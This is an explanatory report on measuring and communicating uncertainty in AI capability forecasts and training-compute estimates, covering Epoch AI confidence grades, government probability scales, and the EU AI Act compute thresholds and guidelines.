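It may never be possible to score that forecast properly. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. The last model on METR's chart, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, was added in May 2026 with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In METR's late November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

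Some analysts therefore convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, which adds one extrapolation to another. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the results with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on AI's performance in their own work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Tasks inside a company are messier than METR's, so some gap was likely even if the conversion was sound. But an official who wants to know when AI will do a department's work needs a figure for performance in real work, and the benchmark trend alone can't provide one.

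## Stating uncertainty for a decision

Officials usually want an estimate to help them decide something, such as whether to write to a developer. An adviser therefore has to turn "5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten" into an answer to their question. The arithmetic takes a minute, but it is harder to find words that an official will read as the adviser meant them, and to know whether the range was wide enough.

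### What a confidence grade covers

Epoch AI grades the estimates in its database as "Confident" (within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of about 31). These ranges are 90% intervals, so about one entry in ten should turn out to lie outside its range. The institute added the 90% figure in a later revision, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Without knowing how often "within a factor of three" should hold, nobody can convert it into a probability or check it against later disclosures.

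Epoch AI grades an estimate by which parts its staff had to assume and how far off each assumption could be. If the developer reported the figures, or everything needed to calculate them, the entry is "Confident". It is still "Confident" if staff had to guess only the utilisation, because a value between 30 and 50% can't change the result by a factor of three. MedBERT is "Likely" because its number format is unknown and could change the compute estimate fourfold. GPT-4 is "Speculative" because the estimate relies on secondhand reports of its chips and training time. Epoch AI marks "Speculative" models with a small question mark on the public chart.

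Each grade describes the least certain of three values (training compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute may be better known than the grade suggests. The grades are also coarse. Taken literally, GPT-4's grade allows anything from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The bottom of that range is below the figure for Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model, and few analysts would consider that value plausible. An adviser with an hour to spare should read the notes on the entry and set a range for the specific case.

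### From a range to a probability

Suppose Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and grades the estimate "Likely". An official wants to know whether the model exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the 10²⁶ figure in President Biden's revoked order. The 90% interval runs from 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁶. Both thresholds lie inside it, so the official can't tell from the range alone whether the model exceeds either one.

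The adviser also needs a shape for the error. The usual assumption is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, as in combining the errors of a cost estimate. Ninety per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so for an interval of a factor f either way, the standard deviation in orders of magnitude is

σ = log f / 1.645

For a factor of 10, σ is 0.61 orders of magnitude. The estimate is 0.70 orders of magnitude above the 10²⁵ threshold, or 1.15 standard deviations, so under a normal distribution there is an 87% chance that the true figure is above 10²⁵. The estimate is also 0.30 orders of magnitude below the 10²⁶ threshold, or about half a standard deviation, so the chance that the true figure is above 10²⁶ is 31%.

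| Grade | σ | Chance of exceeding 10²⁵ | Chance of exceeding 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.29 | 99% | 15% |
| Likely | 0.61 | 87% | 31% |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 78% | 37% |

The central estimate is the same in every row, but a wider error moves both answers towards 50%. If an adviser passes on the 5 × 10²⁵ without the grade, the decision-maker can't tell whether the answer is 99% or 78%.

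Whether 31% is a lot depends on what the official can do. Suppose the official thinks that missing a model above 10²⁶ would be four times as bad as writing to a developer who turns out to be exempt. If p is the chance that the model is above the threshold, writing is worthwhile when 4 × p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 20%. The official should therefore write if the grade is "Likely" but not if it is "Confident".

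The effect of new information on a probability is easy to misjudge. If the developer states that the model is below 10²⁶ and the adviser believes it, the adviser can rule out the top 31% of the distribution. The chance of exceeding 10²⁵ then falls from 87% to 82%, because all the excluded cases were also above 10²⁵.

The 99% is less robust than the 87% because it depends on the tail of the bell curve. Perhaps one "Confident" estimate in twenty contains a plain mistake, such as the wrong chip or model version, and is then no better than a coin toss. Allowing for such mistakes would lower the 99% to 97% and make the chance that the model is below the threshold about four times as high as the bell curve implies.

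For the "Likely" case, the adviser could write:

> This model probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train (nearly a 90% chance) but less than 10²⁶ (about a 70% chance). Our estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Knowing how many chip-hours the developer used would remove most of this uncertainty.

The adviser rounds 87% to "nearly 90%" because neither the grade nor the bell curve is precise enough to justify 87%. If the grade were "Confident", the adviser would instead open with "almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ FLOP".

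### The probability words governments use

In some parts of government, the adviser would have to express these numbers in prescribed words. *Words of Estimative Probability*, an early CIA essay, illustrates the need with the example of an airfield in an aerial photograph. The evidence that the airfield is military is strong but circumstantial, making it about 90% likely, so the briefer needs a phrase that conveys 90%, not 100%.

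In *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives American intelligence analysts seven probability bands, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). The "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) also has seven bands, but with gaps between them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses bands that overlap. In the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), "likely" means 66 to 100%, so everything that is "very likely" (90 to 100%) is also "likely".

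Applied to the six probabilities in the threshold example, the three scales give these words:

| Probability | ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | almost certain | almost certain | virtually certain |
| 87% | very likely | highly likely | likely |
| 78% | likely | in the gap between "likely" and "highly likely" | likely |
| 37% | unlikely | in the gap between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility" | about as likely as not |
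| 31% | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely |
| 15% | very unlikely | highly unlikely | unlikely |

"Very likely" starts at 90% on the climate scale and 80% on the intelligence scale, so an official who had moved from climate policy to intelligence could easily misread it. British agencies already apply their yardstick to AI. In an assessment of AI's effect on cyber threats up to 2027, the National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI will "almost certainly" continue to make parts of computer intrusion more effective. On the yardstick, that means a probability of about 95% or more.

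The British guidance favours words over percentages because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, so a reader might take "55%" as more exact than the analyst intended. That reason is weaker for training compute, where the estimate starts as a number and the probability follows from a stated range. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range, or the whole distribution, when there is enough information to give one.

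All three systems separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, and confidence is how sound the basis for that judgement is. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since "high confidence that it is unlikely" is hard to parse. The British system rates confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. IPCC authors judge the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement between sources (low, medium or high), and use both to choose one of five confidence levels.

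Analysts can use a confidence statement to tell the official how easily a judgement about compute might change. The estimate alone may not show this, even though poor evidence has already widened its range and moved the probability towards 50%. A fair coin and an undisclosed training run can both have a probability of 50%, but the developer could settle the question about the training run with one email. For the confidence statement to be useful in this way, analysts have to explain the level they give. The October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, which turned out to be badly wrong, was among those that used confidence language without explaining it, according to National Intelligence University.

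Practitioners disagree about how fine the scales should be. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst reports that very few of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework. The analyst proposes four bands, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. But in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) found that rounding 888,328 geopolitical forecasts from a forecasting tournament to the width of common probability words made them less accurate. Both may be right, since four bands may suit a phone call to a busy official even though rounding a written estimate loses information.

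### What readers take the words to mean

The best-known misreading concerns the 1961 plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The report's author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

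Surveys show the problem is general. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) cites a review by Mosteller and Youtz of the numbers people usually attach to such words. "Likely" was 69%, which fits all three government scales. "Almost certain" was 86% and "very likely" 85%, so readers hardly distinguish two terms that ICD 203 puts in different bands. "Unlikely" was 16%.

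In the threshold example, a 31% chance of exceeding 10²⁶ is "unlikely" on all three scales, but a typical reader would take that word to mean a probability about half as high. The official whose cutoff was 20% would therefore make the opposite decision if given the word instead of the number.

Better-chosen words help to some extent. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from evidence of how people use probability terms. Readers understood these scales better than the IPCC's or those then used by American and British intelligence. The British authorities say that academic research informed the terms on their current yardstick. An adviser who is free to use numbers can avoid most of the problem by putting the number in brackets after the word.

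### Whether ranges reduce trust

Experts often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

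On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The small drop for the range was not statistically significant in that experiment. Across the four online experiments combined, ranges reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and verbal statements reduced it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source. The sentence also gave readers less information than the range, because a reader told only that a figure "could be higher or lower" cannot tell whether the uncertainty matters. The results therefore only partly compare numbers with words.

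A range printed beside a central figure did not significantly reduce trust, but a range with no central figure lowered it by about half a point. Adding the word "estimated" did not make readers judge the number any less certain. On the divisive subject of immigration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but the range affected them no differently from anyone else.

In the final experiment, run on the BBC News website in October 2019, 1,531 readers of an article on unemployment saw the 3.9% rate alone, as "an estimated 3.9%", or with a range of 3.7 to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not measurably change trust in it or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) supports the main result. In its survey of 10,519 people in several countries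 about COVID-19 statistics, numerical ranges slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

These participants were members of the public, and the ranges were mostly narrow, often within 5% of the figure. Nobody has shown that a minister reacts as calmly to an estimate that could be off by a factor of ten. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers did not judge the number to be any more or less uncertain, because they had nothing to compare the range with. A minister may also miss the difference between "within a factor of three" in one memo and "within a factor of ten" in the next, which is a good reason to convert the range into the chance of crossing the threshold.

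### Whether precise probabilities distort decisions

Within government, intelligence manuals and textbooks have raised a different objection, warning that a precise probability looks more scientific than it is and could make decision-makers reckless. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser call this the "illusions of rigor" argument. They tested it on 407 national security officials, mostly American officers at about the rank of colonel, and on 3,017 people recruited online.

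In the first of two experiments, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or aid mission. Half, chosen at random, saw the chances in words and the rest saw percentages. In the rescue, for example, it was "likely" (or 65% certain) that the hostages were at the site and, if they were, "very likely" (or 80% certain) that soldiers could bring them out alive. Participants then rated their support for acting and for waiting to gather more information, each on a seven-point scale.

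Stating uncertainty in numbers instead of words did not make officials or online participants more reckless. Among 199 officials who read only the rescue scenario, average support for acting fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The online participants also became more cautious. But among the 208 officials who read all three scenarios, support for acting fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.49). The evidence against recklessness is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes mainly from the rescue scenario.

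A simpler explanation for the caution than precision is that the numbers may have described a riskier mission than the words did. The rescue scenario called harm to civilians "unlikely" in one version and gave it a 35% chance in the other. If people usually read "unlikely" as 16%, the mission seemed more dangerous to those who saw the number. The numbers also gave a 52% chance of bringing the hostages home (65% times 80%), whereas typical readings of "likely" and "very likely" give 59%.

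The second experiment gave more support to the sceptics. Participants estimated the probabilities of 35 statements themselves, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, using either numbers or seven set phrases. Officials who used numbers did 14% worse on a standard measure of accuracy, though the gap was 6 to 11% under other ways of converting the phrases into numbers. They chose extreme values more often, probably because "95%" comes easily to someone who feels sure, while a phrase such as "very likely" covers a wide band. The difference was not significant among participants with above-average accuracy.

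The two experiments suggest that an adviser can safely give an official a number, and that a number is probably better than a word. But producing the number takes some skill, and people who lack it do more damage with percentages than with phrases.

### Training people to be calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen nine times in ten. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured the calibration of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, who made 63,130 judgements about world affairs. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers, as statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

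Friedman measured the officials' accuracy with Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. If they are right 57% of the time, they average 0.35, but they would average 0.25 if they said 57% instead. The officials averaged 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated more likely were true more often, but their excessive certainty outweighed the benefit.

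Very short training improved scores. A randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading that earlier officials had been overconfident and saw a chart showing this. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest, and nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. But 0.274 is still worse than 0.250, and each person took only one survey, so the effect might not have lasted.

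Longer courses have a better record. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast world events, gave a randomly chosen group of them an hour of online training in reducing cognitive biases. Friedman reports that the trained group forecast significantly better than the others, and that some of the project's training methods had lasting effects. The project's forecasters were also less overconfident than the officials to begin with. Events they called 95% likely happened about 85% of the time.

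Not all professionals are overconfident. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts were underconfident. They were writing considered assessments as part of their job, whereas the officials in the survey were giving quick answers. A trends researcher's published range is closer to the Canadian assessments, while a guess on a phone call with a ministry is closer to the survey answers.

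Overconfidence can matter a lot in compute estimates. Suppose an analyst's "Confident" ranges, which should contain the truth 90% of the time, contained it only 57% of the time. The real standard deviation would then be 0.60 orders of magnitude instead of 0.29, about the same as for a well-calibrated "Likely" range. In the threshold example, the chance of exceeding 10²⁵ would fall from 99% to 88%.

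Analysts can check their ranges when developers later publish the true figures. Of 20 ranges given with 90% confidence, about 18 should contain the true figure. If only 15 do, the ranges are probably too narrow, because a calibrated analyst would get 15 or fewer right only about 4% of the time. But few closed developers publish their figures, so an analyst may wait years for 20 results. Quizzes on facts give feedback the same day, and Friedman found that officials were overconfident about both facts and forecasts.

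Friedman also found a bias towards saying yes. Half the officials estimated the chance that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. For 280 such pairs, the two average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. An adviser who estimates the chance that a model is above the threshold can guard against the bias by asking a colleague for the chance that it is below, then checking whether the two answers add up to 100%. The IPCC guidance similarly recommends that group members write down their own estimates before anyone speaks.

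### False certainty, delay and selective quotation

The economist Charles Manski has argued for many years against what he calls "incredible certitude", the habit of giving policymakers exact predictions that the evidence can't support. A standard example is the US Congressional Budget Office, which gives legislators a single figure for a bill's effect on the deficit over ten years. Manski thinks it should publish a range. A single figure hides the chance of a bad outcome, and two camps can argue indefinitely over different figures when the evidence is consistent with both.

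Vague language can hide as much as a false point estimate. When General Stanley McChrystal asked President Obama for 40,000 more soldiers for Afghanistan in 2009, he said they offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser point out that the best available chance might still have been too small to justify sending them, and that McChrystal did not address this directly in his report.

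Critics reply that ranges can cause problems too. Van der Bles and colleagues cite researchers who think that openness about scientific uncertainty does more harm than good. One worry is delay, and the rescue experiment provides some evidence for it, since officials who saw numbers were keener to wait. Waiting is sensible if better information is on its way and acting later does little harm. In the threshold example, a letter to the developer might resolve the question within weeks. But if the doubt is about what AI will be able to do in 2030, another month of study will change little. An adviser who gives a range should therefore say what would narrow it and how long that would take. ICD 203 similarly requires analysts to name developments that would change their judgement, where appropriate. Under the same directive, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong.

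The other worry is that people will quote a range selectively. If an estimate runs from 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer's lobbyist could quote the bottom, which is half the European threshold, and a campaigner could quote the top, which is five times President Biden's. None of these experiments tested how often this happens or how to prevent it. "Nearly a 90% chance of being above the threshold" is probably harder to misuse than a range, because it has no top or bottom to quote. Giving a single point estimate doesn't solve the problem, since opponents can find another analyst with a different one.

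On balance, the case for stating uncertainty in numbers is stronger than the case against it. Where researchers have measured the feared loss of trust, they found it to be small, and the recklessness did not appear. The risk of delay is real, but an adviser can reduce it.

### A probability for legislators

On September 30, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads a small research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. In the five-minute talk, the text of which appears in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo said that AI companies were trying to automate the whole process of AI research, and that it was unclear when they would succeed but it could happen any year now. Kokotajlo added, "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028."

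The sentence is easy to understand and remember. It gives a probability and a date, and listeners can tell from the words "personally" and "guess" that it is one person's judgement, not a measurement. The equivalent official term is "roughly even chance" in ICD 203 and "about as likely as not" in the IPCC's scale. The British yardstick has no term for exactly 50%.

A listener could still misunderstand the forecast. People sometimes say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, which is why the IPCC guidance forbids using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Here 50% is informative because it gives the date that Kokotajlo thinks the event is as likely to come before as after. A headline writer could also shorten the forecast to "by 2028" and leave out the 50% chance that the event doesn't happen by then.

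A single probability for a single date also leaves out much of what a legislator might need. If a law could take effect only at the end of 2027, the legislator needs to know the chance that automation comes first. If the chance were the same every month, a 50% chance by the end of 2028 would imply about 32% by the end of 2027. If Kokotajlo expected most of the risk to fall in 2028, the figure could be half that. Giving a probability for a second date would have taken only a few more seconds. A clear test for "automated" would also help, because without one nobody can tell whether the forecast was right.

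Kokotajlo also asked the government to intervene to shift computing power away from automating AI research. He said in the talk that this research uses around half of the computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share. An adviser to one of the senators could ask whether the senator would still support the proposal if the forecast chance were 20% instead of 50%. If so, there is little point in arguing about the forecast, and the adviser would do better to work out what the change would cost and how to enforce it.

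## From compute estimates to EU rules

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if the models pose "systemic risk". The Act treats a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing this risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act took effect in August 2024 but gave little detail on how to count FLOP.

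Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran a pool of 15 outside experts on general-purpose AI. Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla wrote the pool's study of compute thresholds. Heim and Sevilla had also co-written the 2022 paper on compute trends, so trends researchers were advising on policy here. The Commission published guidelines on the same questions in July 2025, so the advice can be compared with the rules.

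### What carried over from trends research

Erben and colleagues gave the Commission the two methods for estimating compute that trends researchers already used, counting operations and multiplying chips by time. They advised making developers report both estimates and using the geometric mean of the two.

They also used a measured error to decide what developers could ignore. In the comparison of 23 models, the geometric mean typically differed from each estimate by about 18%. They rounded this up to 20% and proposed that developers need not track operations in detail if those operations together use less than 20% of total compute. Tracking them would be a burden, and the total would still be uncertain by about as much.

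The argument is sensible but has a gap, because leaving operations out always lowers the total, while measurement errors can go in either direction. A developer that left out 19% of its compute could report just under 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues partly dealt with this by letting the regulator demand a full count of any technique that worried it.

The researchers acknowledged that their advice could soon be out of date. They wrote that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. Since then, reasoning models had appeared, and DeepSeek had put about 20% of R1's compute into training after pretraining, a shift they would not have expected. DeepSeek was also the only developer of such models to have published details, so much of the advice rested on limited data and informal conversations with AI companies' employees. This uncertainty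 gives officials a good reason to schedule an early review of the rule. R1 also shows a problem with the 20% cutoff, because a developer could have made a slightly smaller shift without tracking it.

### What the job added

The study lists the questions the Commission had to settle: which models the threshold should capture, when to update it, when developers should notify, how to verify what they declare, and how to measure compute. It calls them "difficult to answer from a purely scientific perspective" because the answers also depend on the regulation's purpose and on practical limits.

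Even measuring compute required deciding which operations count. Erben and colleagues would include a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself count under this rule, because they would lose much of their value for training a different model. Failed experiments don't count, even though a company may spend more on them than on the final run.

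A rule based on compute can still miss important operations. The study's example is Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. In one late stage, its developers trained it to prefer more useful answers. This took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model, but raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Regulators cannot use an error margin to decide whether such a change matters.

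A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of when it "becomes known" that a model will cross the threshold, so the timing of notification depends on what "known" means. A year before training, a company may have only a rough idea of the model's size. After training it knows the exact compute, but by then the regulator has had no time to prepare. Erben and colleagues chose the point at which the company commits its chips to the run. One table in their study puts this a few days to two weeks before pretraining, but other parts of the study give one to three weeks and three to four weeks.

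Researchers would forgive that inconsistency, but a company with a two-week deadline would want to know which figure applied. The study also recommends the geometric mean in its main text and the harmonic mean in an annex. For two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4, the two means are only 1.4% apart, but a regulation has to specify one, so drafting it takes a kind of care that estimation seldom requires.

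To verify a declaration, the regulator could compare the developer's two estimates and open an investigation if they differed by more than a factor of ten. It could also ask cloud companies for their records, check whether the model performed unusually well for its declared compute, and protect whistleblowers. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates would not catch a developer that falsified its inputs. Agreement between the estimates would also be weak evidence if the developer had derived its utilisation from the operation count, as Epoch AI did for DeepSeek-V3. An independent check would need evidence such as electricity records or cloud bills. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help to obtain these records.

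The experts also had to judge what burden was reasonable. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so complete logs for every chip would be unwieldy. They suggested that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. When a regulator needs only totals, they preferred the hardware method, partly because it reveals less about a model's design.

### Choosing the 10 to 20 most advanced models

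If officials want a compute threshold to cover every model above a fixed level of capability, they have to lower it over time as training becomes more efficient. To cover only the leading models, they have to raise it instead, because the largest training runs keep growing.

Erben and colleagues recommended the second purpose, using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advised raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP. They argued that a threshold of 10²⁵ would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. The threshold does not have to capture every dangerous model, because the Commission can still designate one that falls below it.

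Their forecast of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP was extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Even the lowest figure is above 20, so the forecast supports their claim that 10²⁵ is too low for this purpose. It is much less useful for deciding how many people to hire. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all 36 only evaluated models, in a year they could spend nearly two person-years on each of 20 models, or less than one person-week on each of 2,007.

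The case for 10²⁶ in particular is weaker. The study contains no forecast of how many models would exceed that figure, so it doesn't establish that the number would be between 10 and 20. Choosing 10 to 20 is also a policy judgement about how much the regulator can do and how many companies should bear the cost.

Any fixed threshold would soon need revision because, at recent growth rates, training compute rises tenfold in about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues suggested reviewing the threshold every six months, with each review allowing for a doubling. They also considered an automatic rule that would keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Grok 4 is the largest run that Epoch AI has estimated, so this rule would give 5 × 10²⁵ today, half of what they recommended in 2025. Companies could influence such a threshold by choosing what to disclose.

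### How the guidelines compare with the advice

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They could not raise the 10²⁵ threshold, which is in the Act itself. On the counting and reporting of compute, they agree with the experts in some places and differ in others:

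| Question | Erben and colleagues | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| How should developers estimate compute? | Both methods, then the geometric mean | Any method, accurate to within 30% |
| Can they leave out small operations? | Yes, if together under 20% of the total | No general exemption for small operations |
| Do failed experiments count? | No | No |
| Does writing non-public synthetic data count? | Generally no | Yes, including text the developer discards |
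| If ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each are combined into one, what is the total? | 10²⁵, the largest single model | 10²⁶, the sum |
| When should a developer first estimate and notify? | When it commits the chips, before pretraining | Estimate before pretraining, then notify within two weeks |

It is plausible that the experts' advice shaped the guidelines, but neither the similarities nor the rest of the public record establishes it. The Commission writes that it took the pool's input into account, and its questions and answers about the guidelines also mention the pool's expertise, but neither document attributes a particular rule to a particular expert. Some of the agreement probably comes from the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose and already point out that developers plan their compute in advance and so can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. Both estimation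 methods were also in common use. The study's final version came out after the guidelines, since its editors call them "recently published", although the pool had given its input earlier.

The Commission also had to set a lower threshold in the guidelines, to separate general-purpose models from other models. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. The criterion is indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

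To set its compute criterion, the Commission used trends researchers' methods. The Act's recitals mention models with at least a billion parameters, so the Commission estimated the compute of eight models of roughly that size. The estimates ranged from 0.75 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. One of the models, an image model, took 200,000 chip-hours. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and estimated about 10²³ FLOP for it. At 30%, the estimate would have been 0.65 × 10²³, below the criterion.

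The figure proposed in the public consultation was 10²². The Commission then decided that several of its smaller examples were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained them only for research. Removing them helped raise the figure tenfold. Choosing which systems to include is a familiar problem in fitting trend lines, but here the choice affected which companies had legal duties.

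### The disagreement over synthetic data

Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate reusable training text, because they liken such text to text written by people. It is also hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, or which model generated it. Even the compute used per example is unclear, since a developer may generate ten or a hundred answers to keep one.

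The Commission could not easily follow this advice, because Recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts. The guidelines therefore include the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out the compute used to train the model that generated them.

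The difference can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, selected from 10 trillion that a model with 500 billion active parameters generated privately. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, generating all 10 trillion took 10²⁵ FLOP. The experts' total is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the threshold for systemic risk, while the Commission's is 1.12 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above it.

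Under the experts' rule, a developer could move compute from training into generating data and never count it. The Commission's rule closes most of that gap, but a developer could still avoid counting the data by publishing them. It is also harder to comply with if the data came from another company's closed model, because the developer may not know that model's size. The Commission's rule fits the Act better, and an adviser who had started from the legal text would probably have proposed something similar.

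This applies only to the 10²⁵ threshold. For 10²³, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, which is close to the experts' main rule.

### Why developers can meet the 30% requirement

A 30% margin is more realistic for a developer than for an outsider, who often can't estimate a closed model's compute to within a factor of three. The developer knows the inputs that outsiders have to guess. It chose the number of parameters, the amount of data and the number format, and its systems record how many chips ran, for how long and how fast. It can also make a good estimate before training starts, because it has already planned the run. Erben and colleagues add that any major developer will keep careful accounts of its compute because compute is so expensive.

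The difference matters most near the threshold. If a developer's estimate is accurate to within 30%, the true figure could be on either side of 10²⁵ only when the estimate is between about 0.77 × 10²⁵ and 1.43 × 10²⁵. If an outsider's estimate is accurate to within a factor of three, that range widens to between about 0.33 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵.

A company might plan a pretraining run of 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and later add reinforcement learning equal to 30% of that, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵. The guidelines therefore tell developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life.

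The 30% margin applies to the developer's "best judgement". Unlike Epoch AI's confidence grades, it has no stated probability, so it is unclear whether the true figure must fall within the margin nine times in ten or every time. Developers must also report the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, though with a 30% margin the true value could be from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵. More usefully, they must describe how they reached the number and document their assumptions and uncertainties, much as Epoch AI does in its database.

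### The thresholds in late 2026

The threshold for systemic risk has not changed. In late November, the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which showed the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gave it as 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers amended other parts of the Act that year. They postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

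The Commission could change the threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues had also recommended raising it, mainly because the regulator could examine only a limited number of models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross 10²⁵ within months.

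Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP that are no longer among the most advanced can also argue, when they notify the Commission, that their model lacks the capabilities the Act is concerned with. The guidelines say that these capabilities are relative to the most advanced models and will change over time, which is close to the experts' idea of following the frontier. But the developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

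Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

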